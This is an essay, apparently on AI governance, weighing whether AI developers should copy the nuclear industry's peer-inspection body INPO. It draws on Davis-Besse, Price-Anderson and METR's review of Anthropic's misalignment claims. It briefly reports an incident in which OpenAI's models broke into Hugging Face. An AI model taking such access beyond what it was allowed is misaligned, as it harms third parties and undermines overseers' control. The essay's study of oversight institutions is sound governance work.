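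Several layers of review help much less if the reviewers share an assumption. Suppose three reviewers each miss one serious problem in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same problem one time in a thousand. But if all three assume that a leak would be noticed in time, they could miss the same problem almost one time in ten. AI developers face this risk when outside reviewers see only the company's own report, as METR did in its October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment.

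After the discovery, FirstEnergy needed the NRC's approval to restart the reactor, as the NRC (2002) confirmed in a letter. An NRC task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page. But in 2004 GAO, Congress's audit office, was still urging the NRC to deal with the matter more aggressively (*Nuclear Regulation*). In 2003, INPO started a programme of visits focused on leaks that could corrode the reactor and its cooling system. A specialist on such a visit would be less likely to mistake deposits on the lid for a cleaning problem.

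### The case for copying INPO in AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue that industry bodies like those in aviation and nuclear power can draw on AI companies' own expertise and resources to address new risks. Much of that expertise is scarce outside the companies. INPO solved the same problem by borrowing engineers from operators and matching industry pay, which a government agency usually can't do.

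*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls nuclear power an "unusually effective case of industry self-regulation". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that research comparing AI with nuclear power is also fairly optimistic about domestic safety regulation. However, much of that research concerns government rules and legal liability more than peer inspection.

Peer inspection would give directors a second opinion from people who know the work. An engineer who has run dangerous-capability tests elsewhere would soon notice if a company had discarded three faulty runs or used weak tools. Private grades would also show a board how its company compared with others, which directors can't learn from their own management's reports.

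### The case against

INPO's inspectors compare plants built to relatively few designs that change slowly, so they can use experience from one reactor at the next. AI models and the tests for them change much faster. At the pace Gomez and colleagues estimated, a developer would release six or seven models between two INPO-style inspections.

The nuclear industry is struggling to extend INPO to new reactor designs. Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

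Nuclear operators also have unusually strong reasons to care about one another's safety. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires every operator to contribute if a major accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance. The blogger aashishreddy argues that this gives each operator a stake in the others' safety practices. A single accident can also turn the public against all operators. Germany, for example, decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. AI developers share some of this risk, since a catastrophe could lead to strict rules for everyone. But when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no law required its competitors to help pay for the damage, and a competitor might gain customers from such an incident.

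Competition creates the most awkward problem. Anthropic would be unlikely to show an engineer on loan from OpenAI the evidence it redacted from METR's review. The Deepwater Horizon commission found a similar problem when it considered a body like INPO for offshore oil, where companies use varied technology, guard their trade secrets and worry that cooperation could break antitrust law. It still recommended an industry safety institute, adapted to these differences. Some US nuclear operators now compete to sell electricity and still share safety information, so competition needn't rule out cooperation.

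An AI version of INPO would also lack a strong regulator behind it. No US agency can shut down an AI developer's operations as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom. Most leading developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management work, but Lawfare points out that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared four ways of organising the governance of AI systems in use and rated industry self-regulation the weakest. It found that self-regulation would block three measures because they need a trusted outside body to verify companies' claims. The comparison assumed that the industry had no independent certifier, and the paper says that accredited laboratories or independent auditors could improve the result. INPO has its own permanent inspectors, so the low rating applies less to a body like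 INPO than to the Forum.

A limited version therefore looks more practical than a full copy. Permanent inspectors with no ties to a competitor could examine how each developer isolates dangerous tests, handles alerts and decides to restart after an incident. These practices reveal less about how to build a better model than training methods do, and they mattered most in the Hugging Face incident.

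Boards could adopt Constellation's rule without waiting for competitors to agree. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask for all the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group.
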